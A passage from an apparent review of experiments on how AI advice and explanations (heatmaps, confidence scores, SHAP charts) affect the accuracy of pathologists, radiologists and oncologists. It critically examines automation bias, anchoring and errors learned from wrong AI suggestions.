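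The radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% with only the heatmap (*p* = 0.84), and 77.8% when they also had the prediction and its certainty (*p* = 0.045). When the heatmap alone led them to change an answer, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% otherwise. The model often highlighted the border between the lesion and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were looking for signs such as asymmetry and distortion. They found the maps unintuitive at first but grew more comfortable with them.

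No stage of this experiment showed a prediction without a heatmap, so it can measure the effect of the heatmap alone but not of the advice alone. The radiologists reported that a certainty of 70% to 80% together with a plausible heatmap persuaded them to revise an answer, and all four named certainty as a reason to trust a prediction. A heatmap might therefore help radiologists check advice even if it is useless alone, but the experiment cannot establish this with only four readers and one fixed order of stages.

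### A study in which heatmaps halved errors

A 2026 mammography study reached a much more favourable result. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times between March and June 2024, first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

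The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still believable. The radiologist saw the advice before making a decision in half of these cases and after an initial reading in the other half. In the second group, the researchers counted how often a radiologist changed a correct reading to match the wrong recommendation.

| When the wrong advice appeared | Followed with advice alone | Followed with advice and heatmap |
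|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After an initial reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

These figures set only an upper limit on accuracy, because a radiologist could avoid the suggested error and still be wrong. When wrong advice came first, the radiologists were right in at most 64% of cases with the advice alone and 82% with the heatmap. The second row may understate how often radiologists with a correct initial reading abandoned it, because its denominator appears to include every altered case of that type, even those where the initial reading was wrong.

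After adjustment, the heatmap was associated with 44% lower odds of following wrong advice that came first and 39% lower odds of switching to wrong advice that came second. Reductions calculated from the raw counts are larger, roughly 60% in both cases. Both the adjusted and raw estimates are far larger than any effect in the other experiments, and they apply when the advice is wrong, which is when an explanation is most valuable.

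In the remaining 70% of examinations, where the researchers left the AI's output unchanged, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with advice and a heatmap. AuntMinnieEurope gives no figure for advice alone, so the heatmap's share of this gain is unknown. These examinations also differ slightly from cases of correct advice, because a real model makes some mistakes even when its output is unchanged.

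The fixed order of the sessions is a more serious problem. By the time the radiologists saw the heatmaps, they had read the same 200 examinations twice and had worked with an AI that was wrong in nearly a third of them. They may have remembered some cases despite the gap between sessions, or learned to be suspicious of the advice. If half the radiologists had used the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of experience.

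The heatmap may also have been unusually useful because of how the researchers created the errors. They changed the recommended category, but the heatmap came from the model and presumably still reflected its original output. A radiologist might have seen a bright, well-placed highlight beside an overly reassuring recommendation, which would have been a clue that the recommendation was wrong. When a model makes its own mistake, even a faithful heatmap comes from the same faulty computation and may be consistent with the wrong answer.

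Pesapane and colleagues also tested only six readers at one hospital, too few to outweigh the null results from Jin and from Rezazade Mehrizi. Their study is good evidence that radiologists can become less vulnerable to wrong advice, but weaker evidence that the heatmap was the cause. They used a set of examinations that was half malignant and altered 30% of the advice to make errors measurable, not to estimate how often errors happen in screening.

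### Whether explanations help less experienced doctors

An explanation could be more helpful to someone who would not otherwise know where to look. In the Milan study, when wrong advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases without the heatmap and 20.0% with it. The two most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without the heatmap and about one in six with it. The drop in percentage points was larger for the less experienced pair, but each pair made only 60 such decisions per session, and one unusual radiologist could account for much of the difference.

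A study of chest X-rays offers some support from outside cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Susanne Gaube's group found that doctors in internal and emergency medicine read the images significantly better after receiving AI annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly. An annotation can show an emergency doctor where a small abnormality is, which the diagnosis alone does not, whereas a radiologist has probably found it already. An annotation that wrongly marked a harmless shadow would mislead the emergency doctor as much as a correct one would help.

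The other cancer experiments do not show this advantage. Jin and colleagues found that the AI prediction helped residents and fellows more than senior surgeons, but the pattern of changed decisions was similar in the two groups. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in error between more and less experienced radiologists. Inexperienced doctors may gain more from the advice itself because they have more mistakes to correct.

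It is also unclear who counts as a non-specialist in pathology. The scientists who report screening polyps, and general pathologists who see a rare tumour once a year, may be more like the emergency doctors than like an expert in that organ. None of the experiments described here tested such readers with and without an explanation of a slide.

### Explanations that name clinical features

The neurosurgeons' complaints suggest that a heatmap fails because it marks a location without identifying the feature there. Jin and colleagues propose adding a written description of the feature and why it supports the prediction. A surgeon who read "dead tissue inside an enhancing rim" could check whether the tissue was dead, whether the rim was present and whether both fit the diagnosis.

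Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues came close to testing this idea with their chart of shape, margin and density, terms that radiologists use every day. The group with the chart made no fewer errors. But when the chart was available, radiologists looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so the experiment mainly tested an explanation that people did not read. The chart appeared only when they moved the mouse over an information field, and it closed by itself after ten seconds.

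Readers who opened the chart more often diagnosed more accurately. The named features may have helped, but careful readers are also more likely to open a chart, and in the same experiment, accuracy was higher when radiologists spent longer on a case. Another weakness was that a radiologist had made up the chart's scores to imitate an AI explanation. A fair test would show the features beside the suggestion, where readers would be unlikely to miss them, and derive them from a model so that they could reveal its mistakes.

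The best candidate in pathology is still the coloured overlay from the Gleason study. It labels each gland with its Gleason pattern, which attention heatmaps and Grad-CAM cannot do. A reader who disagrees with the grade can find the glands it was based on and decide whether they are really pattern 4. Repeating the study with a group that sees only the Grade Group would show how much the overlay helps and whether readers without it miss more of the system's errors.

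### Written explanations from language models

Language models can now write the kind of description the neurosurgeons wanted, for any image and any diagnosis. Schirris and colleagues used GPT-4o to test whether a written explanation could predict a risk model's scores, but they did not test whether reading the explanation would improve a doctor's decisions. An explanation could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

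Fluent, confident writing may sound more certain than the evidence allows and so encourage automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly. The experiments with heatmaps cannot settle the question, because a heatmap leaves the doctor to work out why an area matters, while a written explanation also gives the reason. A language model asked to justify a wrong diagnosis can write an explanation as fluent as one for the right diagnosis.

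To test written explanations, an experiment would have to keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the text, with enough wrong diagnoses to measure accuracy on them separately. It would also help to include a group that reads a description of the visible features without an argument for the diagnosis. If that group were more accurate on wrong advice than doctors who read the full explanation, the argument would be causing the extra errors, and developers could remove it and keep the description.

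## Experiments in which the AI advice is wrong

Experiments in which every doctor sees the same AI display cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, but they can measure how often doctors accept wrong advice. If doctors accept wrong advice that is shown with an explanation, the explanation did not prevent those errors, though it may have prevented others.

### Counting the judgements that advice overturns

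In a negative consultation, wrong AI advice overturns a doctor's correct judgement. To identify one, researchers need to know that the doctor was right unaided but wrong after seeing the advice, and that the advice was wrong. In a positive consultation, correct advice leads the doctor to fix a mistake.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 slides correctly without AI. With AI, the doctor corrects 12 of the 20 errors but changes four correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so the total rises to 88. If those four are missed cancers and the 12 corrections are small changes of grade, the AI may have done more harm than good even though accuracy improved.

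The rate also depends on which slides are counted. The same four cases are 4% of all 100 slides and 5% of the 80 that the doctor first answered correctly. If the AI was wrong on only ten of those 80, the doctor followed its wrong advice in 40% of the cases where a negative consultation was possible.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it:

$$
\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}
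$$

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 55% has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, so the advice had a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely, and a negative value means the pathologist moved away from it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, although 0.5 is generally reasonable for well-meant, independent advice. The weight does not show whether the advice helped. Moving from 40% to 55% improves the estimate if the true figure is 60% but worsens it if the true figure is 35%.

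In the liver cancer experiment from *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, AI assistance lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but the average results did not show this. The 11 pathologists averaged 89.8% accuracy alone and 91.4% with AI, a difference that was not significant, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026). Assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the model was right and by 0.25 when it was wrong. A pathologist who would have been right 80% of the time alone would therefore be right about 50% of the time with wrong advice. Both odds ratios compare assisted with unassisted readings, so the difficulty of the slides does not easily explain the fall.

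### Laryngeal biopsies with a confidence score

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, looked for such errors in biopsies of the larynx. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals each diagnosed 115 slides twice, once alone and once with AI, as normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is a precancerous change, and pathologists have no special stain for distinguishing it from early cancer. Two other specialists had set the reference diagnoses.

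The researchers randomized the order of the two readings, spaced them at least two weeks apart, and renamed the slides in between. During the assisted reading, the screen showed the model's diagnosis, a confidence score, a "high" or "low" confidence label, and an attention heatmap that the pathologist could switch on and off.

The confidence score is the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. If the model gives high-grade dysplasia 0.50 and carcinoma 0.40, the score is 10%. If it gives carcinoma 0.90 and high-grade dysplasia 0.06, the score is 84%. This score is different from the chance that the model is right. The model mistook three high-grade dysplasias for carcinoma, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three.

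| Measure | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for carcinoma | 0.827 | 0.888 | 0.846 |
| Specificity for carcinoma | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Sensitivity for high-grade dysplasia | 0.608 | 0.612 | 0.414 |
| Agreement between pathologists (kappa) | 0.616 | 0.736 | – |

The pathologists found more carcinomas with AI and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is weaker than the published *p*-value of 0.029 suggests, because the researchers tested only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The rise in agreement among the pathologists is also ambiguous, because pathologists who follow the same model will agree more often even when it is wrong.

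The eight pathologists each read the test set's 39 carcinoma slides with AI assistance, making 312 readings. They missed the cancer in 35 of these, compared with about 54 when they worked alone. In 19 of the 35, the model had missed it too. All 19 came from six slides, which, judging by the model's sensitivity, were the only carcinomas it missed. In the other 29 of the 48 assisted readings of those six slides, the pathologists recognised the cancer despite the wrong advice.

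Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe all 19 shared misses as induced by the AI. That is too strong for most of them, because the pathologist had also missed the carcinoma when working alone. Only five readings, on four slides, were negative consultations in the strict sense. These make up 1.6% of the assisted carcinoma readings, and some may be ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who reads a difficult slide twice can give different answers without any advice.

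Pathologists with different backgrounds made different mistakes on these slides. One specialist in head and neck pathology accepted the model's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia. Another rejected its diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was still wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis. A recently qualified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted the model's diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, the mistakes most likely to delay treatment.

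All six wrong predictions had low confidence scores. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists did not take these scores into account, but they infer this from only a handful of diagnoses by two people. The paper's description of the panel also adds up to seven pathologists instead of eight, so its comparison by experience is only rough.

The results for the whole panel are compatible with a more favourable view of the confidence score. On high-confidence predictions, AI raised the pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis from a kappa of 0.731 to 0.809. On low-confidence predictions, kappa barely changed, from 0.522 to 0.533. The pathologists may have discounted the uncertain predictions, as they should, or gains on some slides may have cancelled losses on others. Kappa without AI was also lower for the low-confidence predictions, which shows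 that the model was less confident on slides the pathologists already found difficult.

Nearly as many of the pathologists' misses came from rejecting correct advice. In the remaining cases (15 according to the paper, though subtraction gives 16), the model correctly identified carcinoma but the pathologist diagnosed high-grade dysplasia. Twelve of these predictions had high confidence scores. A pathologist who trusted the model less in general might have avoided a few negative consultations but would have missed more of these cancers.

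### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates by eye what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancer cells. Each genetic test requires a minimum percentage. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported an online experiment on this task, and *Stuck on Suggestions* extended the analysis. The participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. They estimated the tumour percentage in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer, and did so again two weeks later with AI. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after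 three-quarters of that time, but participants could still answer afterwards.

The AI was a working cell detector, and the researchers did not invent its errors. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on others, partly because those images came from collections it had not been trained on. The screen showed its estimate beside the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell it had identified with the most confidence. Participants could also display coloured dots over the cells it had detected. A pathologist could in principle see from the dots that the detector was counting the wrong cells. Rosbach and colleagues warn that these explanations may also have increased trust in the AI.

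The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers set a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value. Experts followed the AI across the threshold in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, correcting a mistake in 29 and making a new one (a negative consultation) in 38.

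The AI therefore brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but the changes it prompted at the 25% line were more often harmful than helpful. Both can happen because a large correction may not move an estimate across the line, while a small error may. An expert who moves from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% removes ten points of error without affecting the decision to test. Moving from 27% to 24% when the truth is 26% adds only one point of error but puts the sample on the wrong side of the line.

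The 38 negative consultations are about 7% of all assisted estimates. Those estimates include images on which the AI was right and so could not have caused a negative consultation, which means the 7% does not measure how often experts gave in to wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because such rates depend on how often each system was wrong.

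The experiment also had no group that made both estimates without AI. Someone who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later, and if the AI's wrong prediction was also below 25%, the researchers would have counted the change as a negative consultation. Some of the 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones would probably have happened without the AI.

### Anchoring, haste and experience

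Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a regression that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction:

$$
\text{final}\approx \beta_0+0.55\times\text{initial}+0.44\times\text{AI prediction}
$$

The constant *β*₀ varied from person to person. The AI's prediction counted for almost as much as the expert's own judgement. The weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it, so experts relied more on the advice under time pressure. The advice still influenced experts, though less, when the AI was further from the truth than the expert had been.

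Some of the AI's apparent influence may arise because the expert's and the AI's estimates were based on the same cells. The expert's second estimate would therefore tend to resemble the AI's estimate even if the expert had never seen the latter. The expert's first estimate cannot fully account for this resemblance because it contains random error.

The researchers also used a version of the weight of advice that stays between 0 and 1:

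$$
\text{reliance}=\frac{|\text{final}-\text{initial}|}{|\text{final}-\text{advice}|+|\text{final}-\text{initial}|}
$$

This formula also gives 0.5 for the pathologist who moved from 40% to 55% after advice of 70%, but it ignores direction. If the same pathologist had moved down to 25%, the original formula would give −0.5, while this one would give 0.25, which looks like mild reliance even though the pathologist moved away from the advice. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017), but hurried people may simply give less consistent answers, which would also raise this score. The regression takes direction into account and also suggests that time pressure increases reliance, which makes the effect more believable than it would be from the reliance score alone.

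Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Individual errors varied so widely that, with 19 cases on each side, this difference could be due to chance. A countdown also imitates a busy laboratory imperfectly, because the pressure there comes from the number of cases still waiting.

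More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step through four categories of experience, from under five years to over 15, for a total difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest categories. Only two participants were in the lowest category. Lower reliance helps when the advice is wrong, but it also means using correct advice less.

Experts who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt confident during the assisted round relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI leads people to align with it. Moving closer to the AI's estimate could also make experts more confident, because they then have a second opinion that agrees with theirs.

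### Advice that repeats the doctor's mistake

A count of negative consultations omits cases in which the doctor's first answer was already wrong and the AI made the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examined these cases in the data from the same 28 experts to look for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs.

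The researchers examined cases in which the expert's estimate was more than five percentage points off both before and after AI assistance. In 78 of these, the AI had erred in the same direction as the expert, and its prediction was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate. In another 139, the AI's prediction was more than 15 points from the expert's first estimate.

| | Weight of expert's first estimate | Weight of AI prediction | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
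|---|---|---|---|
| AI close to the expert's mistake | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| AI further away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI more weight when its wrong answer was close to their own, and they were more confident in the result. The weights are less certain than they appear in the table. If an expert's initial estimate is 40%, the AI's is 45% and the final answer is 43%, a regression has little information for determining how much each contributed. The researchers also selected the two groups differently, requiring the AI to be wrong only in the first group. The close group may contain more images that looked straightforward, which could explain some of the difference in confidence.

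The rise in confidence could matter more than how experts weight their own estimate against the AI's. If an expert estimates 35% tumour cells in a sample that contains 20%, and the AI then suggests 38%, the final estimate will be too high whichever number gets more weight. But an expert who feels sure of that estimate has less reason to count the cells or ask a colleague, and the sample goes for a test that may miss the mutation.

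Under time pressure, whether experts followed the AI's prediction depended somewhat less on how close it was to their own. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that hurried experts accept advice more uniformly, so automation bias partly replaces confirmation bias.

### Wrong scores and missed cancers in mammography

Wrong advice appeared to have a much larger effect on radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists gave BI-RADS scores to 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

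| Radiologists | Number | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience had a large effect on their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced group, with an average of more than 15 years in practice, gave the wrong score more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice could send healthy women for unnecessary biopsies.

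The screen also showed a heatmap that could be turned off, according to the figure captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Every radiologist had the heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether it made them more or less likely to accept wrong scores. No radiologist read the mammograms without AI suggestions, so the fall from about 80% to 20% compares two different sets of images, and some of the 12 images with wrong scores may have been difficult anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation.

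Experience protected readers more fully against wrong AI advice in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The AI wrongly marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on ten scans. Three inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI, compared with 19 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

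Experienced screening readers were misled when the AI missed a cancer. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers tracked their eye movements in both rounds. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms it had raised.

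On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, this one included an unaided reading of the same images and used a system that made its own mistakes. The AI marked only areas with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so readers had no mark to question on a cancer that it had missed. A more faithful heatmap would also have been blank there, so it would not have helped them.

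Surprisingly, readers did better on the false alarms, where median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because they called fewer cases suspicious throughout the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The assisted reading always came second, so practice or fatigue might have caused this shift without any influence from the AI.

The eye-tracking data offer some evidence that the readers were not merely tired or hurried, since that should have changed how they looked at all the cases. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), viewing behaviour changed only in cases where the AI was wrong. With AI, readers' eyes paused on the image slightly less often for the missed cancers (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47), and each pause was slightly shorter for the false alarms. But these changes were tiny compared with the loss of sensitivity,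 so less thorough searching may explain only part of that loss. The readers were also new to using AI, and people who knew the product's weaknesses might have searched more carefully where it left the image unmarked.

### Errors that outlast the AI

An experiment that measures negative consultations treats the unaided answer as the doctor's own judgement. That assumption fails if earlier use of an AI has already changed how the doctor judges. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested for such a change in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants, who were not medical professionals, decided whether imitation tissue samples made of dark and light dots showed an invented disease. The sign of disease was a majority of dark dots for half of the participants and a majority of light dots for the other half.

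The supposed AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. It showed a label but no explanation. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students saw ten of these 40/60 samples. Those with the AI misclassified 2.2 of them on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The task was easy enough that people made almost no errors on the other samples.

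In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, the AI advice stopped after 60 samples. The group that had used it then misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% in the group that had never seen it. The AI's mistakes also affected how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the AI assigned an average of 2.9 of five such samples to the category that matched its earlier mistakes, compared with 2.2 in the other group.

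The third experiment used both orders, with 197 new participants.

| Group | Errors on 40/60 samples, first phase | Errors on 40/60 samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

The first group's errors did not change significantly when the AI was removed. The second group had just shown that they could do the task without the AI, but this practice did not protect them from its wrong advice. Across the experiment, 80.7% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this was evidently not enough to make them check its advice on the samples where it failed.

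Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels, or may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again. In doctors, a learned rule could persist until someone corrected it, while lapsed attention should recover after a period of unaided work. The unaided phases were too short to distinguish the two explanations.

These participants had learned their task minutes earlier, and a pathologist with 20 years' training should be much less likely to learn errors from wrong AI advice. But the participants could always use the rule in their instructions. Pathologists have no such simple rule for telling low-grade from high-grade dysplasia, and they may not find out for years, if ever, that a diagnosis was wrong.

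Errors inherited from the AI could also distort the laryngeal study. Some pathologists read the slides with AI first and then alone. If they had learned any of the AI's mistakes, they would have repeated them when reading alone. The researchers would then have recorded a carcinoma missed in both readings instead of a negative consultation. Random order balances the effects of practice but doesn't remove this problem.

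### Error rates and consequences outside the experiment

Researchers add wrong advice to these tests because a short session would otherwise contain too little of it to study. The AI was wrong on 30% of Dratsch's main set and on 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues used. A hospital cannot apply the resulting average accuracy to a product that errs less often. If AI raises doctors' accuracy by three percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong, for example, average accuracy improves as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than one case in 11.

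This calculation assumes that doctors respond to a wrong suggestion in the same way however often they see one, which may not be true. Frequent errors can make people suspicious, and if they do, these experiments understate how much doctors would over-rely on an AI that is rarely wrong. But suspicion does not always develop. In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, people followed the AI's repeated error more often as the assisted phase went on. None of the cancer experiments lasted long enough to show whether months of mostly correct advice would change how pathologists check it.

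The participants also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than at work, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. They often had less information, too. The tumour-percentage images, for example, came without clinical background or other views of the slide. In a hospital, a pathologist can sometimes correct a wrong first reading before signing the report. Four of the six laryngeal carcinomas that the model missed lay in tissue cut at a misleading angle, and a pathologist who suspected this could have asked for a fresh section or a colleague's opinion.

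## Experiments in which doctors use AI to predict survival or cancer risk

An AI survival prediction is harder for a doctor to check than an AI diagnosis. A pathologist who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another section of the tissue or a colleague's opinion, but an oncologist may have to wait months or years to learn whether a survival prediction was right. Researchers avoid this wait by testing doctors on past patients with known outcomes or on fictional patients. They also record treatment plans before and after doctors receive a test result, which shows whether the result changed the plan but not whether the change was appropriate.

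### The I3LUNG models

Immunotherapy helps the immune system attack a tumour, but it gives lasting benefit to only 20% to 30% of patients with advanced lung cancer. The one approved marker for choosing them, a protein called PD-L1, predicts benefit only weakly. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the I3LUNG project, which gathered records of 2,396 patients from six hospitals in Italy, Germany, Spain, Greece, Israel and the United States to find a better predictor. All the patients had clinical and blood data, 1,705 had CT scans and 936 had digitised slides.

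The main models used only nine items: sex, smoking, general fitness, PD-L1, spread to the bones, liver or brain, and two blood measurements. The team trained them on 1,550 patients and tested them on 274 others from the same five hospitals. An outside test used another 251 patients from the University of Chicago, which contributed no training data. The table gives AUCs for a conventional statistical model and a neural network. Disease control means the cancer shrank or stayed stable.

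| Prediction | Conventional model, same hospitals | Conventional model, Chicago | Neural network, same hospitals | Neural network, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 6 months | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Alive at 24 months | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Disease control | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In the same hospitals, both models predicted two-year survival much better than PD-L1 alone, which had an AUC of 0.53. In Chicago, the conventional model's result for disease control was compatible with guessing (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.62). Prelaj and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to differences between the patients, and the Chicago group did live much longer (median survival 22.2 months against 12.5). That explanation is plausible, but any hospital that adopts the tool will have its own mix of patients, so performance could fall there too. A Cox model's performance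 fell less, with a C-index of 0.66 in the same hospitals and 0.65 in Chicago.

Among training patients with complete data, adding slides and CT scans to the nine items raised the conventional model's AUC for two-year survival from 0.60 to 0.72, but similar gains did not appear consistently in the test patients. The images did not improve the neural networks' predictions.

Every patient in the data for the main models had received immunotherapy, so an accurate forecast could reflect general health rather than benefit from the drug. Prelaj and colleagues checked this by testing the conventional model in patients who had received other treatments. It predicted their tumour response poorly, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58. This suggests the model captures something specific to immunotherapy, though a randomised comparison of treated and untreated patients would be much stronger evidence.

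### Twenty oncologists and 100 past patients

For the usability study, the researchers chose 100 of the test patients, 20 of them from Chicago. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors (residents or general oncologists) assessed ten patients each, so every patient had one assessment from each group. The doctors first worked from the clinical data, with a CT image for 35 patients and a slide for 42. They predicted whether immunotherapy would control the disease and which of five bands the patient's survival would fall into, from under six months to two years or more.

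In the second phase, the doctors saw the same material with the conventional model's predictions and two SHAP charts. One chart ranked the nine items by their influence across all patients, and the other showed how far each item had moved the patient's prediction from the average. Video tutorials explained how to read the charts.

| Measure | Doctors alone | With predictions and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
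| Sensitivity for disease control, specialists | 68% | 83% |
| Sensitivity for disease control, others | 77% | 90% |
| Accuracy for disease control, all doctors | 57% | 65% |
| Correct survival band, all doctors | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| Agreement on disease control (kappa) | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant in both groups, and the rise in overall accuracy was just significant (*p* = 0.043). But immunotherapy had controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who answered "yes" every time would also have been right 65% of the time. Specificity, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 29% to 24%, so doctors using the tool recognised only about one in four of the patients whose cancer would progress. Much of the gain came from predicting success more often, which helps if the danger is withholding a useful drug, but not if it is giving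 a toxic and expensive drug to patients it won't help.

The doctors' survival estimates were poor in both phases. Their accuracy rose from slightly below to slightly above 20%, the rate expected from choosing one of the five bands at random. The number of correct answers rose by 14% among specialists and 61% among the other doctors, which fits the idea that less experienced doctors have more to gain from advice.

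The results for wrong predictions are more worrying. Specialists followed 72.2% of the tool's incorrect suggestions about disease control and the other doctors followed 63.6%, while the whole group followed 74.5% of the correct ones. These percentages probably cover only cases in which the doctor had first disagreed with the tool. Both groups assessed the same 100 patients, so if the percentages covered all wrong suggestions, they would share a denominator, but no whole number up to 100 yields both figures. If so, these are negative consultations, and specialists abandoned a correct answer in nearly three-quarters of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it. The percentages may come from very few cases, since 13 of 18 is 72.2% and 7 of 11 is 63.6%. The difference between specialists and the others could therefore be due to chance, but neither group seems to have been good at telling wrong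 advice from right.

This happened even though the doctors had an explanation in familiar terms, as the neurosurgeons in Jin's study had wanted. One possible reason is that the SHAP charts added no new facts about the patient, only how heavily the model weighted the nine items the doctors had already seen. A doctor could use such a chart to notice that the model had ignored something important, such as severe heart disease. The chart seems less likely to help a doctor notice that the weights themselves did not suit this patient.

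The study cannot show whether the explanation helped or harmed the doctors' predictions, because the second phase added the AI's prediction and its explanation together, and any effect could come from the prediction alone. The tested tool used clinical and blood data, not slides, so it offers only indirect evidence about explanations in pathology. No group assessed the patients twice without AI, and the doctors came from hospitals in the consortium that built the tool. The study evaluated the doctors' predictions but did not measure their treatment choices or confidence. Prelaj and colleagues are running a second usability study of the model that also uses slides and CT scans, and they plan a randomised trial.

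### General practitioners and a cancer risk calculator

General practitioners (GPs) have to decide whether vague symptoms justify an urgent referral. QCancer, a calculator built into some British GPs' software, uses a patient's age, risk factors and symptoms to estimate the chance of an undiagnosed cancer. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) tested how 157 GPs in England used QCancer's advice on possible bowel cancer.

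Each doctor read descriptions of 20 invented patients and estimated how many in 100 such patients would have bowel cancer. They then saw the calculator's figure, without being told the calculator's name, and could revise their estimate. Before the task, the researchers told about half of the doctors that the calculator was built from the records of 2.5 million patients and that, in a separate validation, it had given cancer patients a higher risk than patients without cancer about 90% of the time.

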